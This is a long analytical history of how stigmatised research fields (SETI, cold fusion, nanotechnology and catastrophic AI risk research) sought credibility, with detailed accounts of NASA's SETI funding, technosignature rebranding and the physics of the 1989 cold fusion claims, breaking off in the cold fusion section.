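# How stigmatised sciences sought credibility: SETI, cold fusion, nanotechnology and research on catastrophic AI risk

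## How a research field becomes disreputable, and how it can respond

Some research fields spend years or decades outside respectable science. Scientists laugh at them, funding agencies avoid them, and people who work in them risk their careers. Some of these fields later gain money and university posts. Others remain disreputable, and a few win acceptance only after dropping the idea that made them notorious. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), cold fusion, nanotechnology and research on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence have all had troubled reputations.

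Radio astronomers began SETI, the search for signs of alien technology, around 1960. NASA started a formal programme in October 1992, and the US Congress cancelled it less than a year later.

Cold fusion is the claim that atomic nuclei can fuse and release useful heat near room temperature. The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced it in Utah in March 1989. Most of the groups that tried to reproduce their result failed, and within months most scientists thought the claim both false and disreputable. A small community kept working on it, and *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) describes a "modest renaissance", with recent government funding in the United States and the European Union.

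Nanotechnology owes much of its early fame to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that programmable molecular machines could build products atom by atom. Governments later spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but mostly on new materials and very small devices. Drexler's proposal, molecular manufacturing, got little of the money.

Research on catastrophic AI risk examines how advanced AI could cause civilisation-scale disasters, including human extinction, and how to prevent them. It began in the 1990s among futurists whom most scientists did not take seriously. It now has funding, university posts and government attention, usually under the name AI safety.

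### Boundary work

Philosophers have long tried to define what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be one that observations could refute, but philosophers have never agreed on a criterion. Even so, schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and grant agencies fund some physicists but no psychics. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists draw the line in practice. He called this boundary work. Scientists attribute selected characteristics to the methods, values, people or organisation of science in order to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity.

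He found three purposes behind it. Scientists may want to expand their authority into another profession's territory. They may want a monopoly, and so exclude rivals who also claim to be scientists by giving them labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur". Or they may want to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for harmful uses of their work.

The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted to expand the authority of science. He described science as empirical and practically useful when arguing against the clergy, and as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against engineers. A 1982 panel of the US National Academy of Sciences did something similar to protect the autonomy of science. It stressed the gap between basic science and technology when it argued against secrecy rules, but blurred the gap when it reminded legislators what science does for the economy. Gieryn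 argues that the choice of description depended on the opponent, though he accuses nobody of bad faith, since science really is both pure and applied.

His example of monopoly is the closest to the fields compared here. Phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and their leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies argued that Combe's religious and political ambitions corrupted his judgement, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular opinion because no expert would support him. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted one of Combe's hypotheses, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

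Combe failed to win scientific acceptance for phrenology. Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiological psychologists nevertheless adopted some ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, while Combe remained outside the scientific community.

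The anatomists who rejected phrenology had reputations and jobs to protect, but they were also right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Calling an exclusion "boundary work" therefore does not settle whether the excluded claim is true. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn examines phrenology and cold fusion and finds no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science.

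### The giggle factor and the reputation trap

People outside science can also damage a field. The "giggle factor" is ridicule that makes a topic politically risky to fund, whatever its scientific merit. *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* (Veggeberg, 1992) reported that congressional staff used the phrase for SETI's almost yearly troubles. A representative could easily get press coverage by linking the programme with little green men and flying saucers. Although SETI took only about a tenth of one per cent of NASA's $15 billion budget, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee persuaded the House to strike out the proposed $13.5 million, calling the programme a "ridiculous luxury".

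People usually attribute the ridicule of SETI to ufology, the study of supposed alien visits. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), by the astronomer Wright and the anthropologist Oman-Reagan, argues that this explanation is incomplete, because much of physics and astronomy attracts similar pseudoscience, such as crystals, energy fields and quantum healing, and keeps its funding. The paper suggests campy science fiction as another likely factor. Mentioning aliens makes people think first of bad films, so anyone who raises the subject has to begin by defending its seriousness. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. Research in other fields faces ridicule too. American Scientist's *Why Are We Funding This?* (2025) describes the complaint that research sounds silly as long-standing and especially intense at present.

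The giggle factor works on politicians and funders. A reputation trap works on researchers. The philosopher of science Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, uses the term for a topic so disreputable that studying it harms a scientist's own standing, so that evidence for it goes unheard. A trap of this kind can sustain itself:

1. A topic acquires low standing, perhaps after a public failure.
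2. Funders, journals and established researchers keep away, because the association would cost them respect.
3. The field now lacks money for careful experiments, and it lacks competent critics from outside.
4. People inside the field stop criticising one another, for fear of arming their opponents, and cranks move in.
5. Much of the work that results is weak.
6. Outsiders look at the weak work, if they look at all, and conclude that they were right to keep away.

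The physicist David Goodstein saw the loss of criticism at first hand in cold fusion, which he called a "pariah field". In 2021 ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that funds risky energy research, described a "stalemate" over funding in the same field, in which researchers could not get adequate funding without irrefutable evidence, which they could not produce without adequate funding.

A field can fall into a similar vicious circle without any failed experiment. In *Searches for Technosignatures*, Wright (2019) counted only five people in the United States who had ever earned a physical sciences doctorate with a dissertation mainly about SETI. Most practitioners were in effect hobbyists who wrote papers in their spare time. When NASA asked participants at a 2018 workshop about the state of the art, they replied that someone would first have to train and support scientists to determine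 it.

Price thinks the reputation trap is irrational because the reasoning behind it is circular. Critics ignore new cold fusion results because they consider the subject pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because attempts to repeat the original experiment failed in 1989. He is right about the circularity, but reputation also saves labour, since nobody can examine every strange claim, and Price himself grants that reputation traps help to keep ordinary science stable. He is also an advocate of cold fusion. In 2015 one of his main examples was Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. Price said that scientists ignored Rossi for reasons of reputation. By 2019 he had conceded that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence and that there were signs of dishonesty. As far as anyone can tell, scientists who ignored Rossi on reputation alone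 missed nothing. How much a wrong dismissal would matter in other cases is a question of inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

### Where the stigma comes from

A field can get a bad reputation from a claim that failed its tests, a claim that nobody can test yet, or association with people who embarrass it. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another.

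Cold fusion became disreputable because of failed replications. Its supporters say that most of these were too hasty, and they may resent the jokes, but only an experiment that other laboratories can repeat would answer the original objection.

Claims that nobody can yet fully test are common in the other three fields. Detecting a signal would settle the question for SETI, but an empty search rules out only the places and frequencies searched. Nobody has built the general-purpose molecular machines that Drexler described. The most decisive evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself. Sceptics can fairly call much of this work speculative, but speculation alone does not make a field disreputable. In a reply quoted by Wright and Oman-Reagan, the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand point out that astrophysicists searched for black holes for decades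 before they had compelling evidence that any existed. Astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, faced a stigma like SETI's, according to *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* (2018), but by 2017 it was one of NASA's top research priorities.

Having embarrassing supporters is the weakest reason to dismiss a claim, since a true statement stays true when a crank repeats it. Outsiders still use it as a quick guide to what deserves their time. SETI researchers could at least say they had no ties to ufologists. Research on catastrophic AI risk was in a more awkward position because its founders were transhumanists and singularitarians. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities far beyond present limits. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and rapidly transform the world, and think people should work to make this go well.

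### Four ways to respond

*Rebranding* means giving a field or organisation a new name to shed old associations. The astronomer Jill Tarter coined "technosignatures" in 2007 for any detectable sign of technology beyond Earth, and most cold fusion researchers now call their subject low-energy nuclear reactions, or LENR. Wright says Tarter's term "seems to have helped" at NASA. A new name can distance a field from disreputable groups and past embarrassments, but it cannot fix a failed experiment, and critics can transfer their objections to the new name.

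*Distancing* means publicly separating a field from its founders, or from disreputable groups and claims. It is boundary work in which researchers in a suspect field exclude some of the field's own people or ideas. Gieryn remarked that the rhetoric used to separate science from non-science would also serve to separate specialties and theories within science. The trouble with distancing is that it may exclude the people who care most about the original question.

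A field can also *borrow the standing of a respected institution*, as Price did deliberately. In 2012, while planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, he remarked that people regarded some of its topics as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said that this was why the project was important. They decided to use the names of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters as a "reputational counterweight" that would make neglected risks more respectable, so that others could judge which deserved attention. The founders saw the similarity between the fields, and a workshop the centre held in 2017 had speakers on AI risk, nanotechnology risk and cold fusion.

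When a field relies on an established institution's reputation for credibility, the result can be *institutional capture*, in which an institution with its own aims takes over the field's name, money or agenda. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an institution that lends its name usually also decides whom to hire and which projects to fund, and it tends to prefer work that suits its existing business.

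The remaining strategy is to *narrow the claim* to something testable. In 2021, ARPA-E planned to do this for LENR. It would first look for a single experiment that worked on demand and convinced scientists outside the field, and only then fund broader work on whether the effect could supply energy. Unlike the other strategies, narrowing addresses the scientific objections directly. But the part of a claim that researchers can test now is not always the part that made the claim important.

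### Judging the results

This section compares the four fields by whether each gained money, posts and publications, and whether anyone is still studying its original question. Neither criterion comes from the literature.

A field can gain money and posts yet neglect its original question, because funders support work under the field's name and that name can come to cover different work. Once grants arrive, researchers in neighbouring subjects have reason to describe their existing projects in the new terms, and reviewers favour the more respectable topics. After some years, most people working under the name may never have studied the original problem. This had partly happened to the search for life beyond Earth by 2017. Wright and Oman-Reagan found astrobiology flourishing at NASA while SETI was almost absent from the agency's research, although they could see no scientific reason to look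 only for unintelligent life. The number of grants for studying extraterrestrial life was therefore a poor measure of support for the search for other civilisations.

Losing a question is not always bad for a field. Psychology was better off without skull-reading, and it kept Gall's more useful idea that different parts of the brain do different things. So the second yardstick records only what happened to a question, not whether it deserved to survive.

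It is hard to draw lessons from these histories mainly because the fields differ in whether their central claims are true, and truth affects success. *Fringe Theories* (Gradowski, 2024) recounts how geologists ridiculed continental drift, the idea that continents move, for much of the first half of the twentieth century, then celebrated its early defenders after 1967. Evidence, much of it from the ocean floor, changed their minds. But the idea also returned under a new name, plate tectonics, with an account of how the movement works, so an observer who looked only at strategy might have credited the new name for its acceptance.

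Gradowski argues from cases like continental drift that scientists should be far more tolerant of fringe theories. She says ridicule delayed important research, including work that helps to predict earthquakes and volcanic activity. Her definition of "fringe" deliberately leaves aside whether a theory is true. It depends on how far the theory is absent from its discipline's journals, whether it focuses on anomalies or reinterprets familiar data, and how many scientific norms it breaks. She also reports the physicist Robert Park's objection that fringe evidence never gets stronger, as with the Loch Ness monster, which nobody has clearly photographed after decades. Even the Cambridge centre, in a grant application that argued for supporting mavericks, admitted that later work has failed to vindicate far more fringe proposals than it has vindicated. The success of continental drift therefore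 doesn't show how likely other fringe theories are to succeed.

If most physicists are right that the reported cold fusion effect is not real, no new name or patron could have made the field a normal science, so its long rejection is poor evidence against the strategies its supporters tried. SETI is different because a search can be good science even if it finds nothing. In research on catastrophic AI risk, the evidence has changed, because warnings that sounded like science fiction in the 1990s concerned machines that did not exist, and AI has since become much more capable. The field changed its names and found patrons over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed to its new standing.

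## SETI: from a cancelled NASA programme to technosignatures, 1959 to 2026

### The first papers and Project Cyclops

SETI started out respectably. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison argued in *Nature* that a civilisation wishing to be noticed could send a narrow-band microwave signal across the galaxy with fairly little power, and that a radio telescope tuned to the right frequencies might pick it up. Wright counts their paper among the field's four founding papers. In the others, Freeman Dyson proposed looking for the waste heat of alien industry, Ronald Bracewell for probes in the solar system, and Robert Schwartz and Charles Townes for laser signals, but most of the money later went to radio.

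The astronomer Frank Drake tried the radio method in 1960. He listened to two nearby stars for two months and briefly thought he had found something, which turned out to be a secret military radar. For a small meeting the next year he wrote an equation for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R* · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L

The seven factors in the Drake equation are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Drake estimated that there were about 10,000 detectable civilisations, but scientists had hard data for only one of the factors. He meant the equation as a way to organise discussion.

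NASA became involved through John Billingham, a doctor who had worked on the Apollo spacesuits. In 1971 he and Barney Oliver, a former research chief at Hewlett-Packard, wrote Project Cyclops, a study that proposed an array of a thousand radio dishes, each 100 metres across, at a cost of $10 billion. NASA never built the array. Stephen Garber, a NASA historian, published a political history of the programme in 1999 and revised it for NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015). He writes that Cyclops left many people believing SETI was all or nothing, "and thus SETI got nothing for several years". Funding began in 1975, with $140,000 for design studies under Morrison.

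### Proxmire, Sagan and two neutral names

NASA asked for a separate SETI line in its budget for fiscal year 1979, according to a 1980 article by the space policy analyst Marcia Smith. Senator William Proxmire responded in 1978 with one of his "Golden Fleece" awards for wasting public money, and Congress refused the request. Wright says that this ended the programme, but the budget table in Garber's history shows NASA spending $300,000 on SETI in 1979 and $500,000 in 1980. Funding fell to zero only in fiscal 1982, after Proxmire sponsored an amendment against it. Proxmire's 1978 attack disappointed Representative Don Fuqua, who chaired the House subcommittee on space science, and according to CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little* the defeat led to congressional hearings on SETI.

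The astronomer Carl Sagan then went to see Proxmire and persuaded him that the science was sound. Proxmire agreed to stop opposing SETI, and Congress gave it $1.8 million for fiscal 1983. Sagan also published a petition in *Science* with 70 eminent signatories, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and David Baltimore. A National Academy of Sciences survey endorsed the search in the same year. SETI gained credibility from these respected supporters, though it helped that Proxmire was willing to listen.

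By the mid-1980s the programme was formally called the Microwave Observing Project, a title that did not mention aliens. For several years its budget of $1.5 million to $2.4 million a year was too small to attract much attention. It drew criticism again in 1990, when the Bush administration asked for $12 million. Representative Silvio Conte said he would rather spend 75 cents on a supermarket tabloid with reports of aliens than millions on looking for evidence of them. Congress nevertheless provided $11.5 million.

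In 1992 NASA renamed the project the High Resolution Microwave Survey, a name that described its method but not its purpose. Garber attributes the change to continued political pressure, and Billingham, in the same volume, says that Congress ordered it. NASA also moved the project from its Life Sciences Division to Solar System Exploration and made it part of a programme to find planets around other stars.

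The new name had little chance of disguising the project. Members of Congress had argued about it for years under its previous names, and NASA publicised the start of the search. It began on 12 October 1992, 500 years after Columbus reached America, with speeches and invited journalists at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico and a simultaneous ceremony at Goldstone in California. KQED, a California broadcaster, suggests that Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada may have learned of the launch from a newspaper. At a later budget hearing, he told NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, that something in the budget "doesn't pass the smell test".

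### Why Congress cancelled the search

NASA had planned a ten-year search costing about $100 million. One team used Arecibo to examine nearby Sun-like stars, and another surveyed the whole sky from Goldstone. After almost a year, the Arecibo team had completed 200 hours of observations. Both teams had picked up signals that looked promising, but none had lasted.

On 22 September 1993 Bryan offered a last-minute amendment to end the programme. The Senate passed it, and a conference with the House agreed, leaving $1 million to close the programme down. Bryan said that the programme's funding would build 150 houses in Nevada, and in a press release he hoped for an end to "Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". According to Wright, Bryan also quietly let NASA know that including a SETI programme in any future budget would put the agency's entire budget at risk.

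Garber thinks the programme's low cost made it easier to cancel. Its engineers built much of their own equipment, so no large aerospace company had a contract to defend and few congressional districts stood to lose jobs. Congress was looking for cuts to reduce the deficit, and NASA had little political influence left after fighting to save its space station. SETI also fitted no established discipline. It used radio astronomy to investigate a biological question, and neither biologists nor astronomers fully embraced it. Some planetary scientists resented its arrival in their division because it brought no money and they did not want to be associated with its troubles.

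Bryan also differed from Proxmire in that he would not hear the case for the programme. The project scientist, Jill Tarter, and her colleagues spent more than a year trying to arrange a meeting with him. His office finally called at the last minute, when nobody from NASA was available. The programme manager, Gary Coulter, said that every opponent he had known who heard the case had at least become neutral.

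Some scientists thought the search was unlikely to succeed. The biologist Ernst Mayr judged most of Drake's factors improbable. He argued that only one of the some 50 billion species that have lived on Earth has developed technology, so the chance of success was practically zero. Sagan replied that such arguments were no substitute for observation. Wright and Oman-Reagan have since compared SETI with searches for dark matter particles, which may also find nothing but receive public money with little controversy. *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* argues that SETI has an advantage over those searches, because humans prove that nature can produce a technological species. That would not have persuaded Mayr, whose objection was that there was only one example. But his doubts were about the odds of success, and even quite sceptical scientists thought the search was worth about $10 million a year despite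 those odds. No major scientific organisation seriously disputed the method.

A new name could do little about these problems. It did not bring the project contractors or the support of an academic discipline, and it did not get anyone a meeting with Bryan. The earlier rescue had depended on personal persuasion and the signatures of eminent people. The renaming mostly meant that supporters had to explain the new title.

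### Private money and what it cost

Oliver raised $7.5 million from wealthy Californians. Donors included the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the founders of Hewlett-Packard. The SETI Institute, a non-profit founded in 1984, took over the search of nearby stars and called it Project Phoenix, but nobody took over NASA's survey of the whole sky. The institute had already worked for NASA as a contractor. NASA lent equipment, and Billingham moved to the institute, as The Scientist's *Private Money Keeps Hunt for ETs Alive* reported the year after the cancellation. Between February 1995 and March 2004, the institute's astronomers examined about 800 stars, analysing almost two billion radio channels for each.

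In 2001 Allen gave $25 million towards an array of 350 dishes in California. The institute raised another $25 million. Together the money paid for 42 dishes, and the Allen Telescope Array began work in 2007. The array cost about $2.5 million a year to run and use. When the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the State of California cut their support in 2011, the institute had to shut it down for most of the year. It reopened in December after a public appeal brought in $200,000 and the US Air Force agreed to collaborate.

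The largest private commitment came in July 2015, when the investor Yuri Milner's foundation promised $100 million over ten years for a search called Breakthrough Listen. By 2018 it was spending far less than that rate, according to *SETI is Part of Astrobiology*, but it has still collected a great deal of data. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes how it first installed recorders on large telescopes in West Virginia and Australia to survey thousands of nearby stars. Since 2023 it has worked entirely by "commensal" observing, in which SETI equipment analyses the incoming data while other astronomers choose where the telescope points. This is much cheaper than buying telescope time, and the other astronomers give nothing up. The ten years ended in July 2025, but the search continued. In November 2026, *Agentic AI Joins the Search for Extraterrestrial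 Signals* (Cowing, 2026) reported that Breakthrough Listen and the SETI Institute were bringing AI agents into their daily work.

Smaller groups also depend on donations. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot 2026) reports on a search of more than 70,000 stars with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia. The search has detected about 100 million candidate signals, all from human technology. If astronomers examine *n* stars and find nothing, they can be 95 per cent confident that the fraction of stars with a detectable transmitter is below roughly 3/*n*, with a correction for signals that the software would miss. Margot's limit is about six stars in 100,000 within 20,000 light years. It applies only to transmitters that beam continuously towards Earth at the frequencies searched, with over two thousand times the effective power of Arecibo's old planetary radar. The limit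 therefore doesn't rule out most possible civilisations, but it does answer the complaint that SETI produces no knowledge until it finds a signal.

A less obvious drawback of private funding was that it did little to train new researchers. The NSF pays for the training of students along with research, while donors mostly paid for equipment and observing. Wright thinks this is one reason the field remained so small. Of the five Americans who had earned SETI doctorates in the physical sciences by 2019, four had studied at Harvard under one physicist, Paul Horowitz, and only two of the five were still astronomers. The field's bibliography had fewer than 2,000 entries, and just 66 had more than 20 citations. Donors' preferences also shaped the science. The three gifts of over $10 million went mostly to radio searches, while almost nobody funded a search for artefacts in the solar system, although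 Bracewell had proposed one in 1960.

Training has improved since then. Penn State founded a SETI research centre in 2020, and about 200 undergraduates and 20 graduate students have taken the course Margot has taught at UCLA since 2016. The numbers are still small, and most of the students will presumably work in other fields.

Success with donors also weakened the case for public money. Kevin Kelly, a former Senate staff member, told Garber that Project Phoenix disproved the claim that SETI would die without Congress. NASA's 2015 astrobiology strategy described traditional SETI as "currently well-funded by private sources".

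### Astrobiology grows without SETI

While SETI looked for donors, NASA's search for simpler forms of life expanded. Astronomers discovered the first planet around another Sun-like star in 1995. In 1996 scientists announced that a Martian meteorite might contain microfossils, and Vice President Al Gore chaired a meeting about the implications. The claim remains unproved. NASA started a formal astrobiology programme that year. Goldin thought biology was in some ways the future of space research, and he added an Astrobiology Institute in 1998. It grew to more than 700 scientists at 15 sites.

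NASA mostly left SETI out of astrobiology, and its 2015 strategy declared that "Traditional SETI is not part of astrobiology." *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* recounts that NASA's main calls for research proposals from 2015 to 2017 mentioned SETI only in lists of what applicants should not propose. Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* points out that Congress had never forbidden NASA to support such work. Bryan's threat seems to have kept its effect without a statute. Wright, Elowitz and colleagues (2024), in *SAG Proposal*, a set of slides asking NASA to form a SETI study group, call the result an "institutional aversion". They note drily that NASA continued "Martian hunting" after 1993 by looking for microbes.

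In 2019 NASA's inspector general audited the agency's awards to the SETI Institute and gently criticised the agency for funding so few searches for technology. NASA gave a more respectable defence in reply, saying that astronomers' ten-yearly surveys of research priorities had praised SETI but had not recommended that the agency pay for it since 1991. Wright considers this perverse, because NASA was using vague praise as a reason to do nothing. The reply was nevertheless accurate, if incomplete, and it shows that an endorsement has little effect unless it names a funder.

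The institute itself adapted by dividing its work in the mid-1990s into a centre for SETI and what became the Carl Sagan Center for astrobiology. Garber thinks one aim may have been to help the astrobiology work, and the organisation as a whole, survive politically. Much of what the institute supports today differs from the original search. Topics in its June 2026 grant round included life detection on Venus, the habitability of distant planets, protein modelling and whale communication (SETI Institute, 2026).

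By keeping SETI at a distance, astrobiology avoided a political risk that some planetary scientists had feared as early as 1992. But it would probably have prospered anyway, because it had new planets, a famous meteorite and an administrator who liked biology. The loss to SETI is easier to establish. Astrobiology trained scientists who could write mission plans and argue for them, and the resulting missions trained more scientists. SETI had few people to write plans, so advisory committees heard little from it and had little to recommend.

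### The technosignature rebranding

Tarter coined "technosignature" in 2007 because "SETI" could mean a radio technique, the institute in California or the whole effort to find intelligent life, and officials confused the three. Her term covered lasers, industrial pollution in a planet's atmosphere and abandoned machinery as well as radio. Unlike the name "High Resolution Microwave Survey", which concealed that project's purpose, it made clear what researchers were looking for. It also resembled "biosignature", the word for a sign of life in astrobiology, a field NASA already supported, and so implied that the two searches belonged together.

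For a decade the term "technosignatures" made little visible difference at NASA. That changed in 2018, when the House of Representatives considered a bill that used the term and would have required NASA to spend $10 million a year on such searches. The provision never became law, but NASA prepared for it by holding a workshop in Houston from 26 to 28 September. Jason Wright and Dawn Gelino edited the workshop's report, *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018). Michael New, a senior NASA research official, told the participants that people at the agency associated "SETI" with the cancelled radio programme. He said the newer word was "freighted with less history" and "doesn't provoke as many antibodies". This was his personal view, but it is unusually direct evidence that a name can matter inside a bureaucracy.

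NASA removed most of the exclusions, and in early 2019 it explicitly invited technosignature proposals in its exoplanet and exobiology programmes. The exobiology call still excluded radio and microwave searches, which Wright attributes solely to inertia. In August 2020 NASA sponsored a second workshop to draw up a research agenda. One result was *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022), which covers searches using telescopes that other scientists want anyway, even where technosignatures are a secondary goal. Around this time the agency made its first outside grant for technosignatures other than radio signals, according to Penn State's *Wright awarded NASA grant*.

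In 2022 NASA again limited its support for technosignature searches. Its previous exoplanet call had accepted any proposal focused on detecting technosignatures, but the new one accepted them "only if the proposal convincingly demonstrates" that its focus is the advancement of exoplanet science. Margot regards this as a severe restriction, because somebody looking for a transmitter is not primarily trying to learn about planets. By January 2024 Wright and colleagues were reporting that vague or contradictory instructions put off many would-be applicants. The programme has still funded at least one plainly SETI project, a three-year, $480,000 exoplanet grant announced by Penn State for radio and laser searches led by a doctoral student, Pinchen Fan.

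Margot counts 11 NASA technosignature grants from 1994 to 2024, worth $4,189,577 in total, or about 0.0007 per cent of the agency's funding over the period after adjusting for inflation. Two earlier tallies differ from this one because they counted different things. Wright's 2019 paper lists nine grants worth more in total. According to Astrobiology's *NASA Inspector General Audit of the SETI Institute* (2019), NASA officials told the inspector general that year that there had been only three.

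| Count | Funders | Period | What it includes | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA officials, 2019 | NASA | previous 25 years | direct searches for electromagnetic signals | 3 | $1.6 million |
| Wright, 2019 | NASA and NSF | 1993 to 2019 | searches for alien technology | 9 (4 NASA, 5 NSF) | $4.7 million |
| Margot, 2026 | NASA | 1994 to 2024 | technosignature grants | 11 | $4.2 million |

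Wright's total covers fewer years than Margot's but is higher because it includes five NSF grants. The count of NASA grants alone rose from four to eleven, so as many as seven may have followed the workshop. The number could be lower, since Margot's definition may be broader. Wright and colleagues knew of at least three such grants by January 2024.

The rebranding had some effect, but it is hard to separate from the effect of Congress. The name had existed for eleven years before NASA opened its calls, and the agency acted when the House threatened to make it spend money. Political pressure probably made NASA look for a way to fund the work, and the new name probably made that easier. The result was a few grants. NASA spent $12.25 million on SETI in fiscal 1992 alone, nearly three times what, by Margot's count, it awarded over the next three decades. The new name also moved the field towards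 questions that exoplanet scientists already ask, and the 2022 rule made that a condition of funding. In May 2026 Margot reported that the UCLA group still depended mainly on private donors, and most astrobiology money still went to the search for biosignatures.

### Keeping away from UFOs

SETI researchers have consistently tried to avoid any connection with ufology. They announce no signal until others have checked it, and in 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted a protocol on how to handle a detection. These precautions were good scientific practice in any case, but they gave researchers little protection in Congress, where Conte and Bryan joked about tabloids and Martians.

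In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review published in May 2026, Vidal, Fields and colleagues question how far this distancing should go. If alien probes could reach the solar system, they argue, it would be odd to search the Moon and the asteroids but rule out the Earth's atmosphere. They add that current data on unidentified objects do not strongly support an alien explanation, but complain that a taboo prevents anyone from getting better data. The taboo they describe is a reputation trap, and popular fascination feeds it by attracting enthusiasts without scientific training. Military secrecy makes things worse because outsiders cannot check classified observations, which encourages conspiracy theories. Technosignature researchers have been ridiculed themselves and want to avoid repeating the experience.

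Three of the authors had endorsed Wright's 2019 paper, which called the confusion of SETI with ufology baseless, so they are not outsiders attacking SETI. Their history of the subject also includes a warning about new names. In the 1950s the head of a US Air Force investigation replaced "flying saucer" with the neutral "unidentified flying object". "UFO" acquired the same associations, and officials later changed it to "unidentified aerial phenomena" and then "unidentified anomalous phenomena". The evidence was no better under the new names, and each one acquired the same stigma.

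The vicious circle that Vidal and colleagues describe is real, but astronomers have other reasons to avoid studying UFO reports. Investigators eventually explain 90 to 95 per cent of them as planets, balloons, aircraft, birds or camera faults, and many of the rest include too little data to explain. Sorting them out takes meteorologists, engineers and psychologists, and the review concedes that a typical SETI astronomer is expert in only a small part of the work. The taboo is also not complete. In a survey of 1,460 American professors that the review cites, 37 per cent agreed that universities should study the subject, and NASA commissioned an independent panel, which reported in 2023 on how to collect better observations. Specialists with calibrated cameras and radar can collect them without help from SETI researchers, who still have trouble getting their own proposals past NASA and so have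 an obvious reason to leave the work to those specialists.

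## Cold fusion: from rejection to low-energy nuclear reactions, 1989 to 2026

### The claim and what physicists expected to see

Unlike SETI, which lost its public funding while most scientists still accepted its method, cold fusion lost scientists' support first. On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann, one of the leading electrochemists of his day, and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a flask. According to Physics Today, Pons later told a congressional committee that the two had spent five years and $100,000 of their own money on the work. They feared that Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, would announce something similar first, and their university encouraged them to go to the press.

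Fleischmann and Pons had passed an electric current between a platinum and a palladium electrode in heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, an isotope with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. The current split the water, and the palladium absorbed deuterium. They said that some of their cells gave off more heat than the current supplied, and more than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

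Measuring this "excess heat" takes some bookkeeping. The power going into a cell is the voltage V times the current I. In an open cell, deuterium and oxygen gas escape and carry away chemical energy equal to 1.527 volts times the current. If nothing unusual happens, the heat coming out should be

heat = (V − 1.527) × I

and anything above that counts as excess. A cell running at 5 volts and 1 amp, for example, should give off about 3.5 watts. But if some of the gas recombines inside the cell, it returns its energy as heat, up to 1.5 watts in this example, and the experimenter may mistake that for excess. The ARPA-E fellow Katharine Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, points out that the reported excess was much smaller than the energy the gas was supposed to carry away, so partial recombination might account for it. In a closed cell all the gas recombines, and the experimenter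 need only compare power out with power in.

Physicists doubted that any excess heat came from fusion, because deuterium nuclei repel each other. They fuse only if they come extremely close or "tunnel" through the barrier between them, a quantum effect that rapidly becomes less likely with distance. Goodstein (1994), in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, wrote that at the spacing found in a deuterium molecule, the probability is 40 or 50 powers of ten too small to produce the claimed effects. Palladium doesn't obviously help, because by Greco's figures the nuclei are farther apart inside the metal (at least 0.17 nanometres) than in a deuterium molecule (0.074 nanometres).

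The other reason was that fusion leaves detectable products. Two fusing deuterium nuclei produce helium-3 and a neutron about half the time, and tritium and a proton the other half. At most once in a million times, they stay together as helium-4 and emit a powerful gamma ray. Fusion that generated a single watt of heat would yield about a trillion products every second, including enough neutrons to kill the experimenters. On the evening of the press conference, a nuclear physicist at Caltech told Goodstein that if the claim were true, both men would be dead.

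A few groups reported neutrons, but not nearly enough to match the heat. Fusion inside a metal could produce watts of heat with so little radiation only if it nearly always made helium-4 and did so without the usual gamma ray. Goodstein saw no way for the metal to cause this. The fastest process in a metal crystal takes about a billion times as long as the nuclear reaction, so the surrounding atoms are effectively motionless while it happens.

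### Five weeks of tests

Laboratories around the world immediately tried the experiment. Sandia National Laboratories ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and found no heat, tritium or neutrons, according to a June summary for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989). Sandia also recorded "unexpected" false positives in its neutron detectors, which suggests that a hopeful group could easily have fooled itself. Beaudette, who defends cold fusion, lists MIT, Yale, Caltech and the British laboratory at Harwell among those that never saw the effect despite intense effort.

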